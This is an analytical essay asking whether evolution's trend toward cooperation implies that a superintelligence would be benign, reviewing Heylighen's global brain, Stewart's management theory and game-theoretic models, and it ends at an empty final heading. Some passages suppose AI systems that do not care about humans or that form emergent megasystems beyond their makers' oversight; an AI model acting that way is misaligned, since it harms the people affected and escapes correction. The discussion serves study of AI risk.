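# Does evolution's trend toward cooperation mean that superintelligence would be benign?

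## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some writers expect, based on the history of life, that it would treat people well. Genes came together in cells, cells in animals, animals in colonies, and human bands in states that trade with one another. At each step, former competitors began to produce together what none of them could produce alone. These writers reason that if evolution runs toward cooperation on ever larger scales, an intelligence far beyond ours should be further along the same trend and should therefore cooperate with us too. The evolutionary half of this argument owes most to the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the Australian evolutionist John Stewart and the American author Robert Wright.

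Stated carefully, the argument's conclusion is that a superintelligence would be benign, meaning that it would leave humans alive, free and no worse off, whatever its motive. If the argument were sound, a superintelligence would be safe without anyone making it so. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. According to the summary of his book *Superintelligence* in Goertzel's (2015) paper of the same name, Bostrom argues that advanced AI could be a major existential risk and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps even confining it to a small set of approved researchers. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument has little reason to want such rules, and if the argument is wrong, they give up the rules in the situation Bostrom warns about.

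### Natural selection and the prisoner's dilemma

Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, the variants that leave more offspring become common and the others die out. Nobody plans this process, called natural selection, and its outcome depends only on how many copies each variant leaves.

It is not obvious how evolution could produce cooperation. Heylighen uses wolves to illustrate the problem in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolution of Cooperation*. A pack can kill a moose that no single wolf could kill, and he calls the extra meat synergy, meaning the gain from acting together beyond what the wolves would gain in total by acting alone. But a free rider, a wolf that hangs back during the hunt and then eats from the kill, gets the meat without helping to hunt. It has more energy left for raising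 pups, so free riders should spread, and a pack made up entirely of free riders catches no moose. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton wrote in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that cooperation had been a difficulty for evolutionary theory since Darwin.

Game theorists have a standard model of the same trouble, the prisoner's dilemma, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation came up with in 1950. Two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses Axelrod's payoffs:

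| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If player B cooperates, player A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. If both had cooperated, each would have gotten 3.

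Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of its payoffs more than on their exact values. A lone defector must get the most (here 5), followed by each player in mutual cooperation (3), each player in mutual defection (1) and a lone cooperator (0). The players must also be unable to do better by taking turns at cheating each other, which here would average 2.5 a round, less than 3. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Prisoners' Dilemma*, Heylighen uses 10, 5, 0 and −10 instead, which makes the synergy easy to see, because the two players' points add up to 10 if both cooperate and to zero otherwise. That makes it a non-zero-sum game, in which both players can win or both can lose. He grants that the temptation to defect is sometimes missing in real cases. A lazy wolf that is given a rabbit by another wolf may still eat less than if the two had brought down a deer, and then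 it has no reason to be lazy.

The same result holds for players that don't reason. If the points are offspring and the players are animals that inherit their move from their parents, defectors multiply at the expense of cooperators. This is the sense in which Heylighen (1992), in *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation*, calls anything that copies itself under natural selection intrinsically selfish. Axelrod and Hamilton found that when the same pair may meet again, cooperation based on reciprocity can start among non-cooperators and, once established, resist invasion. But the one-shot game is the place to start, because anyone who believes that evolution tends toward cooperation needs to explain how cooperators escape it.

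### Superintelligence and the Principia Cybernetica Project

In the abstract of *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), Heylighen describes the coming intelligence as a global brain that spans all the people and artifacts the Internet connects, rather than the machine most people picture when they hear "superintelligence." Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, went further in a November 2025 talk, describing superintelligence as a collective system that has existed for thousands of years (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025).

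The argument needs more support if "superintelligence" means a separate machine than if it means a network of people and machines. A network includes people from the start, which partly answers the question of whether humans will be included, while a separate machine leaves that question entirely open.

Heylighen's version of the argument comes out of the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a complete philosophy on evolution and cybernetics (the study of communication and control in systems of any kind). Valentin Turchin, a physicist and computer scientist, conceived the project. He had to leave the Soviet Union for the United States in 1977 because of his political activity and views. In 1987 he came into contact with the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn, who suggested that many authors could write the philosophy together as linked electronic documents. They formally founded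 the project in 1989, according to *Towards a Theory of Metasystem Transitions*. Heylighen read about it on a mailing list, replied with detailed comments, and joined as the third editor in spring 1990, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*.

The project's central idea is Turchin's metasystem transition, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as single cells did when the first many-celled organisms formed. The editors hold that such transitions happen through blind variation and natural selection, with no designer. They also derive an ethics from this idea. Its supreme values, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Overview of Principia Cybernetica*, are survival and the continuance of evolution, and do not include human happiness. Turchin predicted that people would one day join their nervous systems directly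 and form a single global being. He has since died, and Heylighen, in *Francis Heylighen*, describes the project as "now essentially dormant".

### Five premises

To get from wolves and cells to a benign superintelligence, the argument needs five premises.

1. Cooperation has spread to larger scales over the course of evolution.
2. Selection drove this spread.
3. The same drive applies to artificial superintelligence.
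4. The cooperation that results takes in humans.
5. Being taken in is good for humans.

Premise 1 is about the evolutionary record. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the usual examples of things that rest on cooperation: genomes, cells, many-celled organisms, social insects and human society. Biologists call the biggest steps in that list major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once reproduced alone can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Premise 2 is about the cause of the trend. A trend can be driven, meaning that selection pushes it, or passive, meaning that change began at a lower limit and could go only one way. Premises 3 to 5 are about the future and go beyond biology.

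Each premise does work that the other four can't do, which is easiest to see by letting each fail alone.

Without premise 1, large cooperative wholes might break up as fast as new ones form, even if selection favours cooperators everywhere, so there would be no growth in scale to extend to humans and machines. Without premise 2, the scale might have grown only because life began with single cells and could not start any smaller, so there would be no pressure toward cooperation to act on machines. Without premise 3, one company might build a single machine with no rivals or offspring, and the process that shaped wolves would not act on it. Without premise 4, superintelligent machines might cooperate with one another but treat humans as a wolf pack treats moose. Without premise 5, humans might belong to the larger whole as skin cells belong to a body, which depends on them but sheds them all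 the time.

### The selection route and the insight route

People reach the conclusion in two ways, and the five premises as listed fit only one of them.

On the selection route, competition makes advanced AI cooperative. Among many competing systems, those that work well with others, including humans, get more resources and are copied more, so after enough rounds only the cooperative ones remain. The systems don't need to understand cooperation, just as the cells in a wolf cooperate without understanding it.

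On the insight route, an advanced mind sees for itself that cooperation is best, and so cooperates. Mindplex's *Optionality & Infinite Games* describes an AI that proves a law of ethics, something like mutual benefit by invitation and never by coercion, and cannot "unsee" it afterwards. This route keeps premises 4 and 5 but replaces premises 2 and 3 with three other claims: that cooperation really is best, that a sufficiently advanced mind would discover this, and that the discovery would move it to act accordingly. Evolution's record then serves as a clue to what such a mind would discover rather than as the cause of its behaviour. Of these claims, the third conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal wanted for its own sake).

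"Best" can also mean two things here. If cooperation is best for the mind's own purposes, whatever those are, the mind will cooperate only as long as doing so serves them. If cooperation is morally best, and the mind cares about that, it would keep cooperating even when doing so set back its other goals.

Different evidence bears on each route, so it helps to keep them separate. A finding that customers abandon uncooperative AI systems, and that developers stop building them, would support the selection route but not the insight route. The existence of a single machine with no competitors would undermine the selection route without affecting the insight route. Some who lean toward the conclusion don't make clear which route they mean. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) introduces the work of John Smart and Clément Vidal with the suggestion that ethics and empathy may be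 a natural outgrowth of networked intelligence, and "outgrowth" could refer to either route.

### Cooperative, benign, benevolent

Biologists and game theorists use "cooperation" to mean behaviour that produces a joint gain the parties could not get alone, regardless of their motives. A benevolent being values the good of others for its own sake. A benign superintelligence, as defined above, leaves humans alive, free and no worse off, for whatever reason.

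A superintelligence could be cooperative, benign or benevolent without being all three. It might trade with people to the benefit of both sides but keep them under guard so that the trade never stops, which would be cooperative but not benign. It might leave people in peace only because the losses from a conflict would outweigh the gains, which would be benign but not benevolent. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) describes a superintelligence that would be benevolent but not benign. It would take in the perspective of every sentient creature and so have no special attachment to the human one, and Pearce finds it unclear how it could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth at all.

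Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, discusses a talk in which Joshua Fox made a related distinction. Fox calls good treatment that depends on incentives "instrumental" benevolence, and uses "axiomatic" benevolence for the kind that is part of the mind's own goals. Only the axiomatic kind is benevolence as the term is used here. The instrumental kind exists because others can monitor, punish and reward, and Fox worries that humans may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence.

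The evolutionary evidence is about cooperation, but the conclusion is that superintelligence would be benign. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to connect the two.

### Who draws the conclusion

Heylighen, Stewart and Wright do not all infer from evolution's trend toward cooperation that superintelligence would be benign. Heylighen comes closest. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, from 2000, he called scenarios in which AI systems overpower and replace humanity "groundless", and in 2013 he forecast a global brain that aims at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. But he hedged in the abstract of a later talk, *The Global Brain*, where he saw "a large number of dangers" on the way there.

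Stewart's and Wright's best-known books on the subject, *Evolution's Arrow* and *Nonzero*, both appeared in 2000. Heylighen summarizes them in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. Stewart explains why whoever controls a group ends up with an interest in suppressing abuses within it, and Wright explains how inventions such as writing, money and law turned competition into mutual gain. In that summary, both theses concern organisms and human societies, and neither includes any assurance about superintelligent machines. Stewart is also not quite independent of Heylighen. Ronfeldt notes in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* that Stewart was associated with Heylighen's research group in Brussels when he wrote some of his articles.

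Others have extended the trend to machines. In *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly cites Wright and Stewart on growing cooperation and adds a ninth transition to the eight major ones listed by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. This ninth transition is from human society to a global superorganism of humans and their machines. Kelly first says the transition would happen only if humans benefited directly, and then that he expects both humans and the machine to benefit.

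## Heylighen: synergy and the global brain

Heylighen's theory has to explain how wolves that live off each other's hunting could lead to a worldwide intelligence that looks after everyone. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) makes most of that argument, starting with the problem of free riders. Heylighen finds most explanations of cooperation too weak to account for human society. Selection between groups favours groups of cooperators, but free riders still multiply inside each group. Selection for helping relatives can explain cooperation among ants and bees, because the members of a colony share a mother, but not among strangers in a city. Trading favours isn't enough either, because people in a large society often get no chance to return one.

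Heylighen finds conformism the most convincing explanation. Once a norm of helping others has spread through a group, social pressure makes it hard for anyone to free-ride. Groups whose norms do the most for the group as a whole tend to outcompete the others. He also describes Stewart's proposal, in which a manager takes part of what the group produces and therefore gains by suppressing cheats.

### From specialists to a superorganism

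When people can rely on each other, they can specialise. Heylighen's example is a person who happens to live near fruit trees and finds it easier to trade fruit for meat than to join the hunt. Trading makes this person better at harvesting fruit, which brings more customers, until they do little else. Specialists depend on others for everything they have stopped doing themselves, which ties them more closely to the group.

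From this point on, Heylighen thinks, the main mechanism is what he calls network selection, rather than competition between individuals or between groups. Every specialist takes something in and passes something on, as a baker buys flour and sells bread. Customers keep the suppliers who give them what they need at a good price and drop the others, so only useful links last. In one of his examples, a company gets its news on paper through three organisations: one collects the news, one prints it and one delivers it. If a single firm can send the same news by computer for less money, the company switches. New links also form to use what would otherwise go to waste. Winemakers, for instance, end up with huge amounts of grape seed, and other firms can make a living by extracting medicines from it.

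No one in the network needs to care about the network as a whole. Each member tries to do well with its own customers and suppliers, and as the members keep adapting to one another, the network becomes more efficient.

Falling friction speeds this up. Heylighen uses "friction" to mean the losses that occur when people move goods, money or information. Economists call part of it transaction costs, which include the effort of finding a supplier, comparing prices, building trust and signing a contract. A hospital does better to employ its own cleaners when these costs are high, but when they are low it can hire a cleaning firm that works for many hospitals and knows more about cleaning. The hospital then only has to check that the rooms are clean and can leave the method to the firm. Heylighen expects organisations like this to need fewer layers of managers and to deal with each other more as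 equals.

No one has to direct this coordination, because it organises itself. Heylighen's model is the market, which he compares to the body keeping its temperature steady by sweating or shivering. If a product becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price comes down again, although no buyer or seller is in charge.

The last step is the metasystem transition, in which a loose collection of similar parts becomes an organised whole. Specialisation makes the parts more different, their dependence on one another binds them together, and each process strengthens the other. Heylighen holds that cells became animals and individuals became societies in this way. He calls global society a superorganism, a living system whose parts are themselves organisms, though he cares less about whether the word is strictly true than about how far it helps to model society as an organism.

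The paper supports these steps more with worked examples and other people's models than with measurements. Its main statistical evidence is that countries with more trust and less corruption also have a higher quality of life. This correlation fits the theory, but it would also appear if prosperity made people more trusting.

The bigger issue for superintelligence is that network selection rewards links that deliver what the customer wants for less, and a human worker is one of those links. Heylighen describes how machines first replaced physical work and then began to replace intellectual work. The company that dropped its paper news service had no reason to care what became of the printers. If a machine can do all of a person's work for less, network selection gives nobody a reason to keep the person on.

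In Heylighen's account, people remain relevant to the superorganism because they are also its customers. Its goals come from what the public as a whole demands, so a network in which machines did all the work could still serve human wants. This holds only while the demand comes from humans, and markets respond only to people who can pay.

Heylighen believes that the process increases freedom and diversity. He also observes that individuals, groups and countries find it ever harder to stay out of the global system. A few rain forest tribes still manage it, he writes, largely because global society preserves their niche as a kind of relic.

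### Obstacles to a united humanity

*Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), which Heylighen wrote with the American psychologist Donald Campbell, had been more cautious, and most of its account of the difficulty of cooperation still stands in his later work. Heylighen and Campbell asked how a rise in one system's fitness affects a neighbouring system, where fitness measures how likely a system is to survive and copy itself. If the first system's fitness rises by an amount A, the second's changes by some amount ΔF, and five cases are possible.

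| Relation | Change in the second system (ΔF) | Joint change (A + ΔF) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super-competitive | falls by more than A | negative | trees racing for sunlight |
| Competitive | falls by exactly A | zero | foxes and rabbits |
| Partially competitive | falls by less than A | positive | neighbours that share some resources but not others |
| Independent | none | positive | systems that don't affect each other |
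| Synergetic | rises | positive | the alga and the fungus that make up a lichen |

A tree that grows taller than its neighbours takes some of their light, so they have to grow taller too. They all end up with about as much light as before, but they have used more water and nutrients to build their trunks, and the wind knocks them over more easily. No tree can stop competing, because the others would shade it. Heylighen and Campbell call the general principle suboptimization, meaning that when each part does what is best for itself, the result is usually not the best for the whole.

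Similar creatures are especially prone to such races because they want the same resources and use the same means to get them. Two trees mostly shade each other, whereas an alga can feed a fungus. People are similar to one another, which makes human society a hard case for cooperation. A machine would differ from a person in most respects, which leaves room for exchange, but both might want the same land and energy.

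Heylighen and Campbell also explain why selection tends to improve individuals faster than it improves groups. If a wolf has four possible moves in a hunt, selection on single wolves has four options to sort through. A pack of five wolves has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so selection on packs takes far longer to find the best one. Even a pack that finds it is still vulnerable to free riders.

A shared control that steers all the members in the same direction, and that they can't change separately, can stop this erosion. In an ant colony, the shared control is genetic. The workers are close relatives and only the queen reproduces, so a gene for shirking in a worker can't spread. In people, the shared control is culture. Heylighen and Campbell rely on a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which learners do best, under plausible conditions, to copy what most people around them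 believe. A belief that starts with a slight majority then takes over the whole group. Members become more alike, groups become more different from one another, and the groups with more cooperative beliefs replace the others.

Competition between groups produces cooperation within them, but Heylighen and Campbell note that solidarity within a group usually comes with hostility to outsiders. They call the result "clique selfishness." If people learned to cooperate this way, the growth of cooperation also involved excluding outsiders, and we can't infer from the trend alone whether machines that formed their own groups would include humans.

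Selection between groups also can't make humanity more cooperative once it forms a single society, because no rival society is left to outcompete it. By 2007 Heylighen had a way around this, since network selection works between the parts of a system and needs no outside rival. But network selection favors efficiency, which leaves open whether it would bring the same concern for members that group norms do.

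Transitions of this kind often stop halfway. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss's count of 23 groups of mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen of the groups have many-celled members, but only the plants, fungi and animals developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. Humans, too, are only partly integrated. We compete with the people we cooperate with, which makes us "a profoundly ambivalent social animal", in the words of Principia Cybernetica (1995). Heylighen and Campbell find strengths and weaknesses in all the means we have of restraining one another, including mutual monitoring, conscience, law and markets. They expected the path to integration at the world level to be "long and difficult."

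### The case for a benevolent network

In the 2007 paper, Heylighen describes how the Internet could become the superorganism's brain. Neurons that fire one after another form stronger connections, and he wanted links between web pages to work the same way. If many readers go from page A to page B, the link between the two should get stronger, and rarely used links should fade. A program could then solve problems by starting from a few ideas and following the strongest links outward. In a prototype he made with Johan Bollen, the words "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". Heylighen thought a network could reach a high level of intelligence this way without sophisticated AI programs.

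Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, goes much further, arguing that within a few decades the global brain will acquire practical versions of the attributes that believers give to God. He says it will be omniscient because it will know whatever people need to solve their problems, omnipresent because they will be able to reach it anywhere at any time, and omnipotent because it will be able to provide any product or service at almost no cost. He also calls it omnibenevolent because it will aim for the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

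Trends in technology might plausibly support the first three attributes, but the last, omnibenevolence, is a claim about what the system will want. The paper's abstract bases all of them on extrapolating present trends, technologies and evolutionary mechanisms. The specific argument for omnibenevolence appears in a summary of the paper that Huffington Post (2014) published, in the summariser's words rather than Heylighen's. The summariser admits that this attribute is "the hardest to justify with mechanisms" and relies on trends and correlations instead. The summariser argues that people who are better educated, richer and more familiar with other cultures tend to be less violent and less competitive, and that the global brain will bring education, abundance and connection to everyone. On this argument, a system built on cooperation should emerge, and war, slavery and dictatorship should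 end.

The correlation between education and peacefulness may well be real, but it has large exceptions. Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world when it started a war in 1939. Even if the correlation held everywhere, it would only be a fact about people. On this argument, the global brain becomes more benevolent because education makes its human members gentler, so a machine without human members would not gain that benevolence.

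Heylighen may not be equally sure of all four. In a 2017 text, he again compares the global brain to God and lists omniscience, omnipresence and omnipotence, but not benevolence. The omission may only be an accident of phrasing.

A system that aims at the greatest happiness for the greatest number could also fail to be benign. It might make a minority much worse off to please everyone else, or overrule people's choices because it expected them to be happier that way. The second problem could grow out of an idea in the Huffington Post summary, that the global brain may recognise people's goals better than they do and make suggestions accordingly. People can refuse a suggestion, but claiming to know better is also the usual excuse for overruling them.

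In the same abstract Heylighen names four main dangers on the way to this utopia:

- Failures could cascade through a world in which everything connects to everything else.
- What he calls psychological parasites could spread and make people lose touch with reality.
- People could lose abilities as they settle into an unnatural, passive way of life.
- Changes that come too fast could set off a conservative backlash.

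He thinks precautions such as a "global immune system" can prevent the worst of this. The first danger follows from his theory, since the low friction that lets useful things travel easily does the same for computer viruses, infectious diseases and stock market panics. The second looks more pressing now than it did in 2013, as chatbots have become daily companions for many people. But none of the dangers he lists comes from a machine with goals of its own.

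### What this promises about a separate machine

Heylighen deliberately left such machines out. His 2012 paper *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked what would follow if people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines. That machine could design a still better one, and repeating the process might lead to a superintelligence. One precaution Chalmers discussed was to let such a machine develop inside a simulated world with no way out. Heylighen answered that intelligence needs rich, constant interaction with the outside world to grow, so he expected superhuman intelligence to come from the global brain.

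Heylighen also argued that people's values come from biological evolution, the culture they grew up in and their own experience. In his view, a programmer could not write all of that into a closed machine, and the machine could not develop it either, since it would have no ancestors, no society and no life to learn from.

It follows that a closed machine would have no values that led it to treat people well. This didn't alarm Heylighen, because he expected stand-alone AI to make little progress. His hopes were for a different scenario, which he calls "fundamentally optimistic" in the abstract of his 2015 talk. He offers it as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about out-of-control superintelligent robots. He thinks such predictions neglect both the promises and the limitations of self-organization.

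The forecast about stand-alone AI has not held up well. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. They have no bodies or childhood, and most of their information about the world is secondhand. Yet by 2026 the best of them could write working software, solve mathematics problems that most mathematicians cannot, and carry out long computer tasks with little help.

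This missed forecast also weakens Heylighen's case for a benign outcome, because he held that a closed machine would lack both human values and ability. If he was right about the values and wrong about the ability, people can build a very capable machine that doesn't care about them, and his theory of synergy gives no reason to expect it to treat them well.

A defender of Heylighen can reply that these models were never closed. They learned from text written by a great many people, perhaps billions if one counts every post and comment, and their developers then adjusted them using people's judgments of their answers. Many of them now search the web and use other programs. Intelligence came out of the network, as he predicted, and attempts to build a mind without all that human material have not produced anything as general. The 2012 paper was therefore wrong about how far a disembodied system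 could get but had a point about where its abilities would have to come from.

The same reply weakens his claim about values. Language models can describe human values in great detail, so much of what culture teaches does reach them through text. But knowing what people value is different from valuing it, and the orthogonality thesis is about that difference.

Even on this generous reading, the network that produced these systems differs from the one Heylighen hoped for. In *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web, he wrote that no person, organization or computer controls the global brain. The most capable models of 2026 mostly run on servers that a few companies own or rent. Those companies used the public's writing to build the models, and they decide how to train them, who may use them and when to switch them off. Heylighen's account of benevolence depends on the public's wishes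 steering the whole, but a company can put its own wishes first.

Heylighen's recent work still centres on people. *The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2025) offers an evolutionary worldview for the "noosphere", an older name for the sphere of human thought that surrounds the planet. The "third story" is that the universe evolves toward greater complexity, intelligence and integration, and that people can take part by working together and looking beyond their selfish interests. This is an attractive ethic for humans, but it gives no assurance about machines outside the noosphere, or about machines inside it that don't share the ethic.

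### A network that nobody controls

The American philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) roughly accepts Heylighen's account of the network but still worries. In lectures at the University of Lisbon, she defended the claim that many humans are becoming nodes in a global brain network, then raised what she calls the AI Megasystem Control Problem. AI services that belong to different companies may organise themselves into larger systems that nobody designed and nobody can see into. Alignment techniques, which aim to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, may not work on these larger systems.

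Schneider describes these megasystems as weakly emergent, a term philosophers use for behaviour that follows from the parts and their interactions but that people can't in practice predict without watching the whole system run. Heylighen's example of the stock exchange shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that every trading program does exactly what its owner wants and sells when prices fall. One fall makes the programs sell, and their selling pushes prices down further until the market crashes. No program has malfunctioned, so a developer who tested each one alone would have found nothing to fix.

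Heylighen is reassured that nobody is in control of the global brain, but Schneider sees this as part of the problem. A company can retrain its own model or turn it off if it misbehaves, but when the misbehaviour comes from the way twenty companies' services interact, no one is clearly responsible and perhaps no one can see where it starts. Schneider also connects the global brain with surveillance, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and technology that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. People would be included in such a network and might still be much worse off.

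Heylighen points out that when animals evolved a circulatory system, microbes could also travel through the body more easily, and white blood cells then evolved to deal with them. He expects global society to develop its own defences in a similar way if it avoids catastrophes in the short term. These defences would include international institutions and programs that recognise intruders as immune cells do.

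The argument depends heavily on that condition. Animals evolved their immune systems over a very large number of bodies, as those with poor defences died and others survived. There is only one global society, so if its defences are too slow or too weak, no other society will be there to carry on with better ones. The kind of selection that gave animals their white blood cells therefore can't protect it. People would have to foresee the danger and build the defences on purpose.

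## Stewart: making cooperation pay

John Stewart, like Heylighen, thinks life on Earth could become a single global whole, but he doesn't expect it to happen by itself. In *The deep meaning of deep evolution with John Stewart*, an interview by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke for Voices with Vervaeke, he says he has never worked as an academic. He considered a career in evolutionary biology in the 1970s but found the field hostile to big questions, so he pursued them on his own.

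In *Evolution's Arrow*, Stewart (2000) compares people who saw a direction in evolution with the evolutionists who came before Darwin. Both groups had noticed a pattern but couldn't explain its cause, so others could dismiss it as imaginary. Stewart set out to refute the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that nothing in evolution drives general progress.

He warns that progress in evolution may not be progress for humans. An animal that gets more food by terrorising its own kind has improved in evolutionary terms. Nation states are superior to tribes in the same sense because they have replaced tribes over most of the planet, but he thinks members of earlier tribes arguably had happier and more meaningful lives. So the trend he describes doesn't by itself support premise 5, that being taken into the larger whole is good for humans.

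### Why complex cooperation is rare

Stewart (2017), in *Evolutionary Possibilities*, observes that complex cooperative organisations tend to be extremely successful but have rarely formed. Some simple arrangements give cooperators a benefit in return. Two of these are traded favours and family ties, which Heylighen found too weak to account for human society. Help can also pass in a circle, as on a grassland, where the grass feeds the grazing animals, the grazing animals feed the predators, and the dung and carcasses of both feed the grass.

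Stewart thinks none of these arrangements can explain how a complex cell or an animal came about. Free riders can join any of them. The arrangements also have no way to match what members receive to what they give, so a member that does a lot for the others may get too little back to survive.

Stewart calls the missing condition consequence-capture. An organisation has it when its members receive enough of the benefits and harms of their own actions to keep those actions at the level best for the whole. Members then serve the group even when they look after only themselves.

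Stewart argues that selection can only favour what already exists and can reproduce, so large cooperative groups won't necessarily evolve even if they would beat everyone else. If free riders ruin a group before it can reproduce, it doesn't matter how well the group would have competed. Likewise, showing that people and AI systems would both gain from cooperating doesn't show that they will cooperate.

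### Ten people and a pot

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem and Stewart's solution. Ten people each have a token worth 1, which they can keep or put in a common pot. The pot triples in value, and all ten people share it equally, including any who put nothing in. If everyone contributes, the pot is worth 30 and each person gets 3, for a net gain of 2. If nobody contributes, nobody gains.

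Each token adds 3 to the pot, but the person who put it in gets back only a tenth of that, or 0.3. Contributing therefore costs that person 0.7, whatever the other nine do, so each person does better by keeping their token. Suppose someone can fine anyone who doesn't contribute, and sets the fine at 0.8.

| One person's choice | Net gain without a fine | Net gain with a fine of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
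| Contributes, and the other nine do too | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Keeps the token, and the other nine contribute | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Contributes, and nobody else does | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Keeps the token, and nobody else contributes | 0 | −0.8 |

With the fine, contributing is better by 0.1 in both situations. A reward of 0.8 for each contributor would have the same effect. Nobody has become more generous, which illustrates Stewart's claim that cooperation can flourish among organisms that keep their self-interest. His own example is a business whose staff share in the profit or loss from a product they develop together.

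The members could try to fine one another, but enforcing fines takes effort. Someone who contributes but leaves enforcement to others saves that effort, so the free-rider problem comes back. It helps to have someone whose living depends on enforcing the rules.

### Managers outside and inside

Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, uses "management" to mean the processes in an organisation that have the power to reward cooperative members and suppress free riders. He says his earlier work, including the 2014 paper *The Direction of Evolution*, showed that management lets former competitors form complex organisations.

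Stewart's oldest case is RNA, a relative of DNA that can carry genetic information and speed up chemical reactions. In early cells, on his account, RNA suppressed side reactions that used up a cell's resources and supported useful ones that would otherwise have died out. This is a conjecture about events billions of years ago, and scientists still disagree about how life began. The modern cases are easier to check. A company's chief executive pays staff who perform and fires those who don't, while a government punishes citizens who dodge their taxes and spends some of the tax revenue on an army that defends everyone.

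In all three cases the manager is separate from those it manages. Management can also be internal, with a copy of the manager in every member. The cells of an early animal all carried the same genes, and these could make them attack mutant or invading cells and feed the cells that did useful work. In a tribe, people grow up with shared norms and punish or exclude anyone who breaks them. This is close to Heylighen's conformism.

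Stewart thinks observers often mistake the effects of an internal manager for spontaneous order, because nobody can see the manager at work. But he considers internal management as controlling as a ruler, and sometimes more so, because a tribe tends to treat people with new ideas as if they were free riders. If he is right, Heylighen shouldn't be much reassured that nobody controls the global brain, because a network without a ruler can still be very hard on members who don't fit in.

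Internal management also makes the theory harder to test. Stewart predicts that powerful management will appear at the start of every major step in cooperation, including steps on other planets. If biologists found a cooperative whole with no visible manager, he could answer that the manager was internal. The prediction is testable only if he specifies signs of internal management, such as cells that starve or kill their mutant neighbours. Animals do have such cells, which counts in his favour.

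*Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (Stewart, 2020) also covers an unusually wide range of cases, counting modern societies as a cooperative transition alongside complex cells and many-celled organisms. Societies don't meet the stricter definition of a major evolutionary transition, because people can have children without a state, and a theory that fits cells may fit societies less well.

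### What keeps the manager from taking everything

A manager needs an income. In the example, nobody pays the fine once it works, so the manager has to take a cut of the pot. The cut makes contributing less attractive, so the fine has to rise with it.

| Manager's cut of the pot | Manager receives | Each member's net gain | Fine must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 6 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
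| Two thirds | 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 27 | −0.7 | 0.97 |

A manager who can impose a fine of 1 can choose any row. In the last row the members would be better off if the group had never formed, but anyone who stops contributing loses even more. The manager and the members together gain 20 in every row, so measured by joint gain, cooperation is as successful with a 90% cut as with none. The power to stop free riding can also keep people in an arrangement that leaves them worse off.

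In the Voices with Vervaeke interview, Stewart says that managers begin as plunderers. He thinks RNA probably started out as free-living molecules that raided one set of chemical reactions and moved on to the next. Later, some managers got more by staying and looking after their source, which he calls farming. His human example is the Mongol rulers. Genghis Khan plundered, and a couple of generations later Kublai Khan governed China and tried to make it more productive.

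This explains why a manager who plans to stay wouldn't choose the last row, since members who lose 0.7 every round soon have nothing left to contribute. But the manager could still take two thirds of the pot forever, keeping the whole gain and leaving the members no better off than they would be alone. "Farming" is an apt word for this, because farmers have a good reason to keep their sheep healthy but also decide when to slaughter them.

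In Stewart's account, competition between managed groups pushes managers to do better than this. Suppose one manager takes 20% and a neighbouring one takes two thirds. Members of the first group have 1.4 each to spend on tools and children, while those in the second have nothing to spare, so the first group should grow faster. But the second group could win if its manager spent its 20 on an army. Competition favours the stronger group, which may not be the one whose members live better, as Stewart's own comparison of tribes and nation states suggests.

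Internal management makes it harder for a manager to exploit the members, because every member carries a copy of the manager. Stewart argues that such a manager bears all the benefits and harms that fall on the members. But the genes in a skin cell can persist after that cell dies, as long as copies of them pass to the next generation through eggs or sperm. So individual members can be expendable even when the manager's interests match those of the whole.

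Stewart thinks modern governments mostly fail his test, because powerful groups use them for private ends and politicians advance themselves in ways that don't help society. In the interview he partly attributes this to the growth of societies, which left fewer of them competing and so weakened the pressure on rulers to govern well. People then had to restrain their rulers deliberately, and he sees the French Revolution and democracy as ways of doing this. He is dismissive of Magna Carta, which he says let the nobles restrain the king but did nothing for ordinary people.

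### Why the next step needs intention

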